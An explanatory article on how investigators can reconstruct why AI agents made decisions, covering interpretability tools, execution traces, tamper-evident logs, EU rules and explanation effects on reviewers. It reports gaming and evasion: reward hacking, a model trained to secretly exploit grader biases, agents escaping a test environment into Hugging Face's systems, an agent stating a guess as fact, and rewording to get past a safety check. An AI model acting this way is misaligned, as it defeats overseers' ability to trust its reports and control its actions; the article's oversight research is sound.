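A probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. To build one for requests from senior staff, an engineer would collect activations from runs with and without such a request, and fit the weights so that the sum is high when there is a request and low otherwise. Probes take so little compute that they can run on every token. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, built probes for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies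 the cheating.

A probe can detect that a concept is present, but it can't show that the model used it. In the invented test, the agent read the comment in all 100 runs and put B first in 64 of them. A good probe would probably give a high score in all 100, including the 36 where the agent didn't put B first.

Probes also go out of date. Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that their accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information was still in the activations. A simple correction restored them in all nine cases. A vendor that updates its model without rechecking its probes could mistake a lack of warnings for good behaviour.

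### Which features are active?

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns its own dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Here $h$ is the activation, each $d$ is a feature, and nearly all of the amounts $a$ are zero. The features have no names, so a person or another model has to label each one, usually by reading the passages where it is most active.

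Anthropic used such features to search training records of Claude Mythos Preview, flagging those with activity at the 99th percentile. In one example from *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label summarises the kind of text that activates the feature, not the model's motive.

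Labels can also miss what a component does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a single unit that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, a password cracker called John the Ripper and the authorship of the Gospel of John. An automated description of when the unit is active doesn't mention John. They argue that researchers gave up on reading individual units too early. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and disputes the main reason for using sparse autoencoders.

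A missing feature does more damage than a bad label because nobody notices that it is missing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Other researchers had taught the model that the software that grades AI answers has 52 biases, all invented, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of them in secret. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for biased grading, and it did not reliably help the agents discover the aim. An autoencoder for an alert-sorting agent might similarly have a feature for payroll servers but none for pressure from a senior colleague.

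### Does changing it change the decision?

An attribution graph estimates how much each active feature contributed to one output by calculating how a small change in the feature would affect that output. This is the same idea as dividing a score among its inputs, applied inside the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 had ignored a tool's result. The model had to use a code tool to solve a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A security agent could override an exposure lookup in the same way, and its log would show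 only the lookup's result and a ranking that didn't match it. However, the graph misses anything that the dictionary of features doesn't capture, and it covers only a single output.

In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to an activation while the model is running to test directly whether that direction affects the output. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it normally used "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction that stood for replacing rabbits with mice, and the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

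Removing "rabbit" completely required adding a change at least half as large as the activation itself. A change that large may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, so the result can exaggerate how much the concept normally matters. Steering can also make a word more likely without changing any plan. A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that no plan exists, because the plan may be in a different layer or spread over several tokens.

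### Turning activations into sentences

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads activations as single words. For each layer, it measures how small changes in the activations affect the words the model later produces, and averages the results over 1,000 prompts. Applying this average to one activation gives a ranked list of words the model is inclined to use. In one example, the list indicated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some search results as an attempt to hijack it.

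Such a list doesn't show how its words relate to each other. If "sales", "urgent" and "severity" all appeared as the agent ranked B, an engineer still wouldn't know which of them had determined the order. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards some of the noisiest data.

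The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed writes whole sentences. It consists of two models, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training has two stages:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer and the reconstructor practise on these summaries. Without this stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
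2. The verbalizer describes new activations, and the reconstructor converts each description back into numbers. The closer the numbers are to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The reconstructor learns from the same examples.

Nobody tells the verbalizer what an activation means, because nobody knows. The only check built into the training is the quality of the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstructions}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

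If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.8 and reconstructing from the text gave 0.2, the score would be 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Anthropic's translators score 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of the second stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

A high score means the text helps identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. In the queue, "the finding with the typo in its title" might be enough for a colleague to pick out B, but it wouldn't explain B's rank.

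### Sentences about things that are not there

False details can even help the reconstruction. Anthropic's translator incorrectly reported that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. The chronicle's name still points the reconstructor towards Korean court history, so training can reward the error.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such claims are in the four translators that Anthropic released for open models. In one test, they gave a separate model only the translator's description and had it pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates. In another, they checked each claim in the description against the text that the target model had read.

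| Model being translated | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions were therefore very informative but mostly untrue. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one translator produced three different names, all wrong. An investigator who read "payroll server" in a description of the alert agent's activity could easily mistake an invented detail for the agent's reason.

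Lek and colleagues compared claims only with the source text, so the last column doesn't measure errors about the model's reasoning. A correct remark about an unspoken suspicion could count as unsupported. They also found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate. Neither result gives much reason to expect that more training of the same kind will solve the problem, though Lek and colleagues limited the increase by using a different reward.

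The reconstructor can't reliably identify false claims. Dingeto changed one detail at a time in the descriptions from the Qwen translator, and the reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of 1,517 details. The true share is probably higher, since the method often missed a topic that was known to be in the activation. In Anthropic's tests, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

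Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. They then look for other evidence to confirm those claims. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language.

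Claims about what a model privately suspects are harder to confirm, because there is no text to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim, that Opus 4.6 was treating a situation as a test, by checking whether it came up more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. They translated the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any translation mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's text never mentioned a test. Rewriting the questions to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

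This is good evidence that the translations carry information about unspoken suspicions, at least on average. It is much weaker evidence about a single response. In one evaluation, mentions of being tested were more common in the model's own text than in the translations, and even translations of tokens right next to those mentions in the text did not include the idea.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

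Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining networks completely has proved difficult, while work on translating activations into text is progressing. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

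That judgement deserves weight because it comes from the people who built the tools. It also fits the evidence above. A monitor can get many details wrong and still be useful if it sends the right cases to a human investigator, but an explanation of one disputed ranking has to get the details right.

One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less valuable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without it than earlier Claude models could. Another reason is a growing need to investigate real incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) recounts that the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) warned that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents with long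 chains of thought.

### A ranking made over hundreds of steps

Suppose an agent ranks a day's alerts in 300 steps of about 1,000 tokens each, or about 300,000 tokens in total. The translator writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating the whole run would produce about 150 million tokens of descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a record longer than about 10,000 tokens. If the comment from the head of sales were visible at 20 of the run's tokens, translating 50 tokens at random would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

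An engineer would do better to choose specific tokens, such as those where the agent reads a lookup result or writes B's place in the list. Probes could narrow the search because they can run on every token. But an activation contains only information the model has at that point. In the earlier case of the miscounted films, activity at step 19 might show the number five, but probably not the film that another agent had overlooked at step 16. These tools can help explain an important step once somebody has found it, but they don't by themselves show how 300 steps fit together into a reason.

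The results also depend on how deep in the model the activity is read. In the hidden-aim experiment, the output of a translator trained on activity from just before the model's midpoint included the idea of biased grading, while the output of one trained on activity from two-thirds of the way through the model included only individual biases.

### Who can look

Unlike rerunning an agent, reading its activations doesn't require the original network or any new searches. An engineer who has the same version of the model and the complete text of a run can feed the text back in and recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences.

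Most operators can't read a model's internal activity, because they rent a closed model and receive only its text. The supplier could examine the activations for them, but they would have to trust the supplier's account of its own product.

A company that runs an open model has more options. Anthropic has released its code and the four translators, which people can try on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal activity. Training a new translator takes specialist skill and a lot of computing power. The second stage of training the one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Translators may also work on customised versions of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared models trained to conceal a word with the original models. They recovered the word in most cases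 by translating the difference in activations. A security vendor could try the same comparison to learn what its own training had changed.

Even expert investigators may have no access to a model's internal activity. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry recounts that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, mainly using about 1,300 transcripts. Their report doesn't mention activations. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

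## Execution traces and evidence records

Investigators who can't read a model's activations can usually read its execution trace, the record of what it did and what its tools returned. A company can keep this record even for a closed model it rents.

The log that the operator obtained earlier gave the result of B's lookup as "not reachable from the internet". That was the agent's summary. The full trace also contains the inventory's own reply:

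| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up A's machine | Reachable from the internet |
| 2 | Looked up C's machine | Reachable from the internet |
| 3 | Looked up B's machine | No record found |
| 4 | Sent the numbers to a calculator, with an exposure of 0 for B | A 19, C 13, B 12 |
| 5 | Listed the findings in the order A, C, B | – |

The inventory had no record of B's machine, and the agent entered an exposure of 0 anyway. If the machine is exposed, B's priority is 21 and B should come first. The operator has time for only two findings, so she would have dealt with A and C and left B, which may be the most urgent.

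The note on the operator's screen, "B: not reachable from the internet", matches the number the agent used but presents a guess as a fact. The trace doesn't show whether B's machine is exposed, but she now knows what to check, and a network engineer could probably tell her in a minute.

### What a record needs to contain

She could find the guess only because somebody had decided to keep the inventory's reply. A useful record contains at least six kinds of information:

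| Information | In B's case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The three findings and the agent's instructions | Nobody can recalculate the order |
| Versions | Which model, instructions and inventory were in use | A rerun may test a different system |
| Tool calls with parameters | The exact machine name that the agent looked up | A misspelled name looks like a missing machine |
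| Results as they arrived | "No record found" | Only the agent's summary survives |
| Options rejected | "Could ask the network team, but will assume 0" | Nobody knows whether the agent considered asking |
| Approvals | Who accepted the order, and what they saw | Nobody knows whether a person checked it |

The record of rejected options is the least reliable of these, because it exists only if the agent writes those options down, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out what mattered.

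A log of every action can still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database query but not what the agent asked for or received. The paper argues that an auditor has to be able to determine what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

The context of an action includes the failed attempts that came before it. Suppose a safety check blocks an agent's email to a customer, and the agent rewords the email, gets a person's approval, and sends it. If the log records only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether it was routine or an attempt to get around the check.

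One missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a company forbids its agents from ranking a finding last if the affected machine is missing from the inventory. If the log omits the result of the inventory lookup, an auditor can't tell whether the agent broke this rule, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on compliance: complied, violated and undecidable.

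### Logs, graphs and explanations

A log lists events in the order they happened. A provenance graph links each result to the steps and evidence it came from. An explanation is a prose account that a person or model writes from the log or the graph.

Many provenance graphs use the vocabulary of PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. It has three basic terms:

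- An entity is a thing, such as the inventory's reply, a number or the ranked list.
- An activity is something that happens and that uses or produces entities, such as a lookup or a calculation.
- An agent is whoever bears responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

In B's graph, the calculation is an activity that used a severity of 9, an exposure of 0 and an asset value of 1, and produced a priority of 12. The ranking program is the agent responsible, acting on behalf of the security team. Anyone who traces the 12 back to the 0 will find that the 0 has no source, because "no record found" contains no exposure value. That gap is easier to see in a graph than in a log of hundreds of lines. However, software that simply links each step to the one before it would connect the 0 to the lookup, and a reader would conclude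 that the inventory had supplied it.

For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates links that record what influenced a step from links that record what supports or contradicts a claim. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, as the empty reply probably did here. A false note in an agent's memory can likewise cause an action without supporting any claim. Support links can't replace the full record, because two quite different runs may have the same support links.

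An explanation is the quickest of the three to read, but writing one can introduce new errors. Whoever writes it may fail to mention that the inventory record was missing, or may give a sensible reason that isn't in the trace.

### Writing an explanation from a trace

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, try to prevent such errors by having software build a structured report first and write the explanation from that. Their method has six steps:

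1. A program converts the trace into a standard format that keeps what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to check separately.
3. At every step of the run, the model judges from the agent's next action whether the agent treated each requirement as settled. It also looks for evidence that would settle the requirement, and must point to the place in the trace that supports each judgement.
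4. An ordinary program discards any judgement whose pointer leads nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry. An optional further check tests whether the cited text really establishes the requirement.
5. The program compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and assigns a label.
6. A language model describes each step and summarises the run, using only what is in the report.

Evidence is internal if it comes from the agent, for example from its written reasoning or from what it entered into a tool. It is external if a tool or the environment returned it. With three yes-or-no questions, there are eight possible labels:

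| Acted as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition |

Vineis and colleagues count the top four as consistent, because the agent's behaviour fits the evidence. The bottom four are mismatches.

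### Labelling the guess about B

One requirement in the queue might be "establish whether B's machine can be reached from the internet". The inventory's reply doesn't settle this, so there is no external evidence. The agent then calculated with an exposure of 0, as if the question were settled. The label therefore depends on what the agent wrote between the reply and the calculation.

| What the agent wrote after the lookup | Internal evidence | Label |
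|---|---|---|
| "No record, so I'll treat B as not exposed" | Yes | Self Grounded |
| Nothing | No | Ungrounded |

Both agents make the same guess and produce the same ranking, but only the silent agent gets a label that counts as a mismatch. When an agent states its assumption, that statement counts as evidence for the assumption. A strict version of the check in step 4 might reject an assumption as evidence, and a reader who knows what Self Grounded means could take that label as a warning.

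Even the silent agent might not stay flagged. The method also counts what an agent enters into a tool as internal evidence, so one step later the 0 that the agent sent to the calculator could count as support for itself. The label would then change from Ungrounded to Self Grounded, even though no one had learned anything about B's machine. A security team using this method would be wise to investigate both labels.

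The labels also can't reveal a mistake in the external evidence. If an outdated inventory had wrongly listed B's machine as unreachable, the requirement would be labeled Externally Grounded, and B would still be ranked last when it should be first. Vineis and colleagues say that their method doesn't judge whether the agent's answer is correct.

The labels also don't show how much a guess mattered. If the agent had also guessed which team owns B's machine, that guess could be labeled Ungrounded too, even though ownership doesn't affect the order. Only the formula shows that the guess about exposure mattered, because it gives 21 when the 0 becomes a 1.

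Finally, anything missing from the list of requirements gets no label. In the experiments, the language model wrote the list from the user's goal alone, before the analysis of the run began. A goal such as "rank these three findings" might not produce a requirement about exposure unless the agent's instructions included the formula. The comment from the head of sales, which moved B to first place in an earlier example, would be even less likely to be on the list, because nobody asked the agent to consider it.

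### How well the explanations matched the traces

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. The questions came from GAIA, which requires skills such as searching the web and reading files, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The researchers ran two of their own agents on both sets and added traces from TRAIL, a public collection.

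A human annotator built the structured report for 32 of the traces. The researchers measured what share of the annotator's entries the software reproduced, counting an entry as wrong if any part of it differed. The full method scored 0.816. When the same language model filled in the whole report in one go, it scored 0.061, and 74% of its reports had no entry completely right.

Most of the difference therefore came from dividing up the work and checking the pointers. But the scoring was strict, and the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is small. A stronger model might do much better in a single attempt. The full method also did worse on the TRAIL traces (0.644) than on the researchers' own agents (0.842 and 0.904), perhaps because the TRAIL traces contain mostly the agent's reasoning and few explicit tool calls.

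People then rated the explanations. The table gives the share of favourable ratings for explanations produced by the full method, those written from the report the model filled in alone, and those the model wrote directly from the trace.

| | Full method | Model's own report | Straight from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly faithful to the trace | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| Complete | 94% | 48% | 70% |
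| Clear | 94% | 87% | 57% |
| Good overall | 97% | 55% | 22% |
| Good overall, according to a model judge | 91% | 68% | 83% |

The last column covers 23 explanations. In a larger set of 26, people rated 31% good overall. For 99 of the 548 traces, the model failed to write an explanation straight from the trace, even with up to 20 attempts. Some of those traces were too long for it.

The bottom row gives reason to doubt that one model can reliably check another's explanations. The judge, a different language model, approved 83% of the explanations written directly from the trace, while people approved only 22%. The judge gave poor ratings to only three of the 18 explanations that people rated poorly.

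The judge did much better when it could compare an explanation with the full method's structured report, identifying 14 of the 16 explanations that people had found unfaithful. None of those 16 came from the full method, so this result doesn't show whether the judge would detect an error that started in the report.

These tests are a good reason to build explanations from checked records, but they measure agreement with a person who read the same trace, not with whatever caused the agent's decision. Question answering also differs from ranking because a question usually makes clear what the agent has to find out.

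### From a claim back to its evidence

Someone who doubts a conclusion usually wants to work backwards from it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents software for this that runs alongside a coding agent and organises its trace in three layers. The bottom layer contains the raw records. The middle layer groups them into pieces of work and the files or results they produced, and the top layer groups those into phases such as planning, inspecting and validating.

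Six types of link connect the parts. One step can frame, inform or support another, a step can use or produce a file, and a later test can check an earlier result. A reviewer can select the agent's final claim, follow the "supports" links to the work behind it, and open the original records.

In one example, an agent running on GPT-5.5 added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. After the first version passed the tests, the agent checked how existing functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The agent's closing message mentioned one successful test run, but the graph shows which behaviour each of the two runs checked. In the other example, the agent's first script for analysing air pollution failed. The graph connects that failure to the repair, the successful rerun, and the tables and plot behind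 the final report.

Both examples show what the graph makes visible, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether it helps reviewers find more mistakes or work faster. A fixed procedure produces the raw records, but a language model builds the upper layers, and Kim and colleagues warn that its groupings and links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. In B's case, the model might draw a "supports" link from the empty lookup to the claim that the machine is unreachable. The reviewer would discover the mistake only by opening the record and reading "no record found".

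### What moved the decision

A trace shows what an agent did and what information it received, but not which part of that information moved its decision. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define how much a party, such as the supplier of a tool, contributed to a harmful outcome:

$$\kappa = \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{the run}] - \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{the run without that party's decisions}]$$

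The same subtraction applies to a piece of evidence and a ranking. Its second term describes a run that never took place, so no trace can record it. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe κ directly, and suggest approximating it from traces, replays and experiments that remove one component at a time.

In the earlier test, the comment from the head of sales moved B to first place in about 60 of 100 runs, and B would have come first in a few others anyway. The trace of a single run would look the same in both cases, with the agent reading the comment and then putting B first. Showing that the comment usually mattered takes many runs, with and without it.

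B's last place is easier to explain because a known formula produced the order. Together, the trace and the formula prove that the 0 put B last, but they don't show why the agent entered 0. The agent may have taken the empty reply to mean "not exposed", or it may have chosen the smallest number because the calculator required one.

Traces are better at ruling out causes. If a trace shows that the agent never received the information that B's machine runs the payroll, that fact can't have affected the ranking unless the model learned it in training. An engineer can also use the trace to choose which results to change in a replay, so she doesn't have to test everything the agent might have seen.

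### Protecting the record

An intruder who has broken into a company's network has an obvious reason to alter the record of a dismissed alert. So might an employee who approved the dismissal. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

| Level | Protection | What it prevents or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
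| 2 | Hash-chained | A changed entry no longer matches the ones after it |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify the record without trusting the system that made it |

AIDA's ledger, in which agents can add entries but not overwrite them, resembles level 1. Level 2 relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

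$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $H$ is the function that calculates fingerprints, and $h_{i-1}$ is the fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone changed "no record found" to "not reachable" at step 3, the fingerprints of steps 3, 4 and 5 would change. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so level 3 adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

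These methods can prove that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it, but not that the entry was true. For example, a signed note that B's machine is unreachable is still a guess. An intruder who controls the logging software and its key could also sign false entries.

Strong protection of traces seems to be rare. Wang and colleagues found few systems that report tamper-evident traces. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted the model's input without checking it. Security problems are only indirect evidence about record-keeping. The argument is that a project with unchecked tool calls is unlikely to keep records that an auditor could trust.

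Delay doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to recording tool calls. Nian and colleagues also report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. If an agent made five calls for each of the 4,330 alerts an average organisation receives in a day, Aegis would add about three minutes of waiting that day.

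Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would flag about 260 harmless calls a day in the same organisation, so a team might prefer to use it for recording and let fewer rules block calls. Nian and colleagues built the tools behind all these measurements and acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen their case. They also haven't fully audited a working system.

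### Who asked for the action

Records often become incomplete when one agent gives work to another. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows that the second agent fetched the data, but not which agent gave it the task or how it chose the add-on. Aegis similarly records which agent made a call, but only part of the chain of requests that led to it.

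An engineer could give every request an identifier and have each agent pass it on with the work. This is straightforward inside one company but harder when several companies each keep part of the record, use different formats and have reasons not to share.

If the logs are lost, investigators may still recover something from the text the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words, leaving a hidden pattern that someone with the key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, it matched only 21% to 24%. Even a correct match shows only which agent wrote the text, not what that agent had read beforehand, so the method could not have recovered the inventory's empty reply.

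### Private data and storage

The details that make a trace useful can also make it sensitive. An agent that investigates suspicious emails will copy some of them into its log, along with employees' names, customers' details and perhaps passwords. Data protection law, including the GDPR, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, while an auditor would like them to keep everything. Nian and colleagues list possible compromises, such as redaction and restricted access, but have not established which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

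Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to chain only the fingerprints and store the contents separately. The company can then delete an email when it no longer has a right to keep it, and the chain will still match. If somebody later produces a copy of the email, its fingerprint will show whether it is genuine. But an investigator who has only the fingerprint can't recover the text the agent read.

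Text takes little space. The 300,000-token run described earlier would fill a little over one megabyte, so six months of daily runs of that size would fit on a memory stick. Large tool results take more space, as do copies of everything needed for a replay, such as that day's inventory. A company that rents the agent's model may not be able to store a copy of it.

### What the rules require

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. One of the report's ten principles is auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. The principle is not binding. Under the guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, and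 reasoning, including rejected plans, and record how retrieved information influenced decisions. Developers can log what the agent wrote about that influence, but measuring it takes experiments.

The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties, but only for high-risk systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These logs must include the times of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

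Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Companies that supply such systems have a similar duty under Article 19, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Banks must keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

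None of these duties applies yet. The amendment described earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Under the regulation, a system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

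Many systems that sort findings will probably never have to comply. Fraud detection falls under the exception mentioned earlier, and an ordinary company's security alerts don't obviously belong to any high-risk category.

Even where the duties apply, the logs they require may not preserve the reason for a ranking. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a log to include a tool's reply, so a log might record that the agent looked up B's machine without recording that the inventory had no entry for it. Six months may also be too short a retention period for agents with a memory. If an agent looked up a machine in March and saved a note, the company might have deleted the record of the lookup by the time the agent relied on the note in December.

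## Whether explanations help the people responsible

A trace that contains "no record found" for B's machine helps only if somebody reads it. The operator is more likely to read the note on her screen, "B: not reachable from the internet". The note may make her trust the ranking, feel that she understands it and finish sooner, without noticing that the agent guessed.

An explanation can affect four things, and they don't always improve together:

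- Trust is how willing people are to accept the system's verdicts.
- Understanding is whether they know why the system reached a verdict.
- Speed is how quickly they decide.
- Error detection is how often they reject a verdict that is wrong.

Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and speed with a clock, but error detection takes more work to measure because they need cases where they know the system is wrong. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Peters, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments and found that it is still unclear how explanations, people's perceptions and real outcomes are connected.

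### More trust, fewer errors caught

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could read the full article, a second saw three passages picked out by a search program, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

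| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row follows from the two above it. If 30% of the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is 0.5 + (right judgements − accepted answers) ÷ 0.6. For the third group, that gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.41.

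People who read explanations were the fastest and most trusting. They accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but they also accepted nearly all the right ones, so their overall accuracy was not significantly lower. They were as confident as the other groups. A company that measured only speed, satisfaction and overall accuracy would probably have chosen the explanations.

This is a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and a reader who finds the justification convincing has less reason to check further. The passages didn't have this effect, perhaps because they supplied information without recommending a decision.

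The experiment's design was unfavorable to explanations. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones (though it sometimes argued against them), but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. However, an agent that writes a note supporting its own verdict is in a similar position, and *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several other studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right.

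Longer explanations don't always increase trust. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), 44 people set up small computer networks with an AI teammate, secretly played by a researcher. In one round the teammate showed its commands and explained them, and in the other it only announced when it started and finished. Participants trusted it slightly less when it explained more (1.77 against 1.96 out of 5) and didn't report understanding it any better. Whether the teammate asked permission for each action or acted alone made no significant difference. Both trust scores are oddly low for a teammate that did its job, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

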